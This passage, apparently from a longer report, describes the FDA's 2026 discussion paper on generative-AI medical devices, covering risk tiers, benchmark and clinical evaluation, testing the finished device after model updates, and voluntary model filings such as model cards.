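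The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet settled what evidence it wants for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

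Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that risk would depend on what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and on the consequences of a wrong output. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that evaluation before sale could combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. The head injury pairs would fit among the benchmark tests but would not replace clinical confirmation.

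The FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the language model inside it. A patching result for the bare model may not hold once a manufacturer adds instructions, a search tool or a safety filter, and an update to the model could make the result obsolete. One question in the paper is how manufacturers would detect such updates. The auditor's pairs could help, because rerunning them takes little compute.

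The paper raises the idea of letting language model developers voluntarily file information about a model with the FDA. Device manufacturers could then refer to it with the developer's permission. Covington mentions model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its tests, as an example of what to file. Such filings might ease the problem of access, because a developer could in principle include patching results, and the regulator could examine them without the developer having to publish the model.
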